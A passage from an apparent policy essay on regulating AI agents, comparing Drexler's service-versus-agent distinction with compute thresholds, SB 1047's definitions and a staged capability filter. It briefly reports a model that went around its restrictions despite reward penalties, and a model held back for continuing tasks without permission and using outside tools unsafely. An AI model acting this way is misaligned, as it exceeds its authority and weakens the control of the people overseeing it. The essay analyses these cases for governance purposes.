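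Drexler uses "agent" in a narrower sense than the usual technical one. A program that repairs one bug and stops is an agent in the technical sense, but Drexler would call it a service.

He also argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not be an agent that pursues reward. GRPO supports this claim, because the reward affects only the updates to the weights and does not appear in $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$, the distribution from which the finished model samples its actions. There is usually no reward when a customer uses the agent.

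This does not show that a trained model has no goals, since training could still produce one that cares about its score. A model could also be dangerous without pursuing reward. In the September incident, OpenAI says that the reward signal already penalized the behaviour correctly, yet the model went around its restrictions to find an answer. The incident fits Drexler's claim that reward and the model's aims are separate, but it is also a reason to doubt that rewards will keep a service within its bounds.

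As an example of what the distinction would mean for regulation, suppose a company trains one model as a coding agent, using reinforcement learning on bug repairs, and sells it in two forms.

| | Repair service | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training method and compute | The same | The same |
| Task | Fix one reported bug | Keep the customer's software working |
| Access | A copy of the project, without internet | Live systems, the internet and a spending account |
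| End of the task | When it submits a repair or reaches 40 steps | None |
| Who puts a repair into use | A programmer who has reviewed it | The agent |

No compute threshold can distinguish these products, because they differ only in their harness and permissions. A rule for large companies or an approval for each training run would not distinguish them either, and OpenAI's guidelines expressly exclude deployment. A host can see which tools the customer used in training, but not where the customer will later run the agent. Registration at release could record the differences if registrants had to report access, duration and human review.

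Capability tests could distinguish the products if the tester gave each one its real permissions. Companies have begun to measure something similar. According to the Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and release a later version. Later training can therefore affect whether a model stays within its authority, even when the pretraining is identical.

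SB 1047's definition of a post-training modification also included changes that involve no further training, such as giving a model access to tools or combining it with other software. A future law could use this wording and require a new assessment when a company turns a repair service into a standing agent.

Competition may make such boundaries hard to keep. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that people will turn tools into agents, and remove humans from the loop once those humans stop contributing, because that works better for those who do it. Drexler's side can reasonably answer that customers often want limits. Zi and Hang describe training an agent to stay within a limit on tool calls by cutting off and penalizing any attempt that exceeds it. The agent can then do as well as before or better. Businesses pay for this because it makes agents faster.

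But a habit learned in training does not limit what the model can do. Another customer can run the same weights in a harness with no budget. The limits on an open-weight repair service are therefore only as strict as its least careful user makes them, whereas a company that keeps the weights private can enforce the limits itself.

### Compute as a first filter

The argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they exempt almost everyone from these rules. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI would use thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look, because it expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where spending on compute is highest. It warns that thresholds could become unreliable even for that if more of a model's capability comes from compute that the rules do not count.

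Lowering the threshold until it covers small agentic runs would give up its main advantage, which is that it spares small projects. At the rental price used for DeepSWE, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs between about $2,300 and $14,000, depending on how efficiently the chips work. Many university groups and start-ups can afford that, and most of their agents are harmless. Under MIRI's procedure, a project a few times more expensive would need two governments' inspectors at the facility. Scher and colleagues set their 10^22 limit partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Their draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe, but a small team would still have to apply for one.

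Research would suffer more than product development, because research groups often train many models to compare them. If a rule required a separate filing for every run above 10^18 FLOP, the web-agent study would have needed up to 1,370 filings. At an hour each, they would take about 34 weeks of full-time work.

A staged filter would cost much less than fully assessing every agent. Suppose 1,000 teams a year train agents with more than 10^21 FLOP, and a full assessment of dangerous abilities costs $100,000. Assessing them all would cost $100 million. If every team first ran a $60 test of general agent ability and only 50 did well enough to need the full assessment, the total would be about $5.1 million. These figures are invented, apart from the rough price of the $60 test, but the saving depends mainly on how many teams the first test rules out. A single first test would miss a specialist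 agent that does badly on software tasks but is dangerous in some other field, so the regulator would need a few different tests.

Such a filter needs only a short declaration from the team naming its base model, tools and scores. Regulators could reserve inspections and advance approval for agents that score well. Keeping the requirements light for other teams matters because much of the public evidence about agentic post-training comes from runs between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, by groups that published their methods and failures. A rule that stopped those groups from training agents would make regulators rely even more on what the largest companies choose to disclose.
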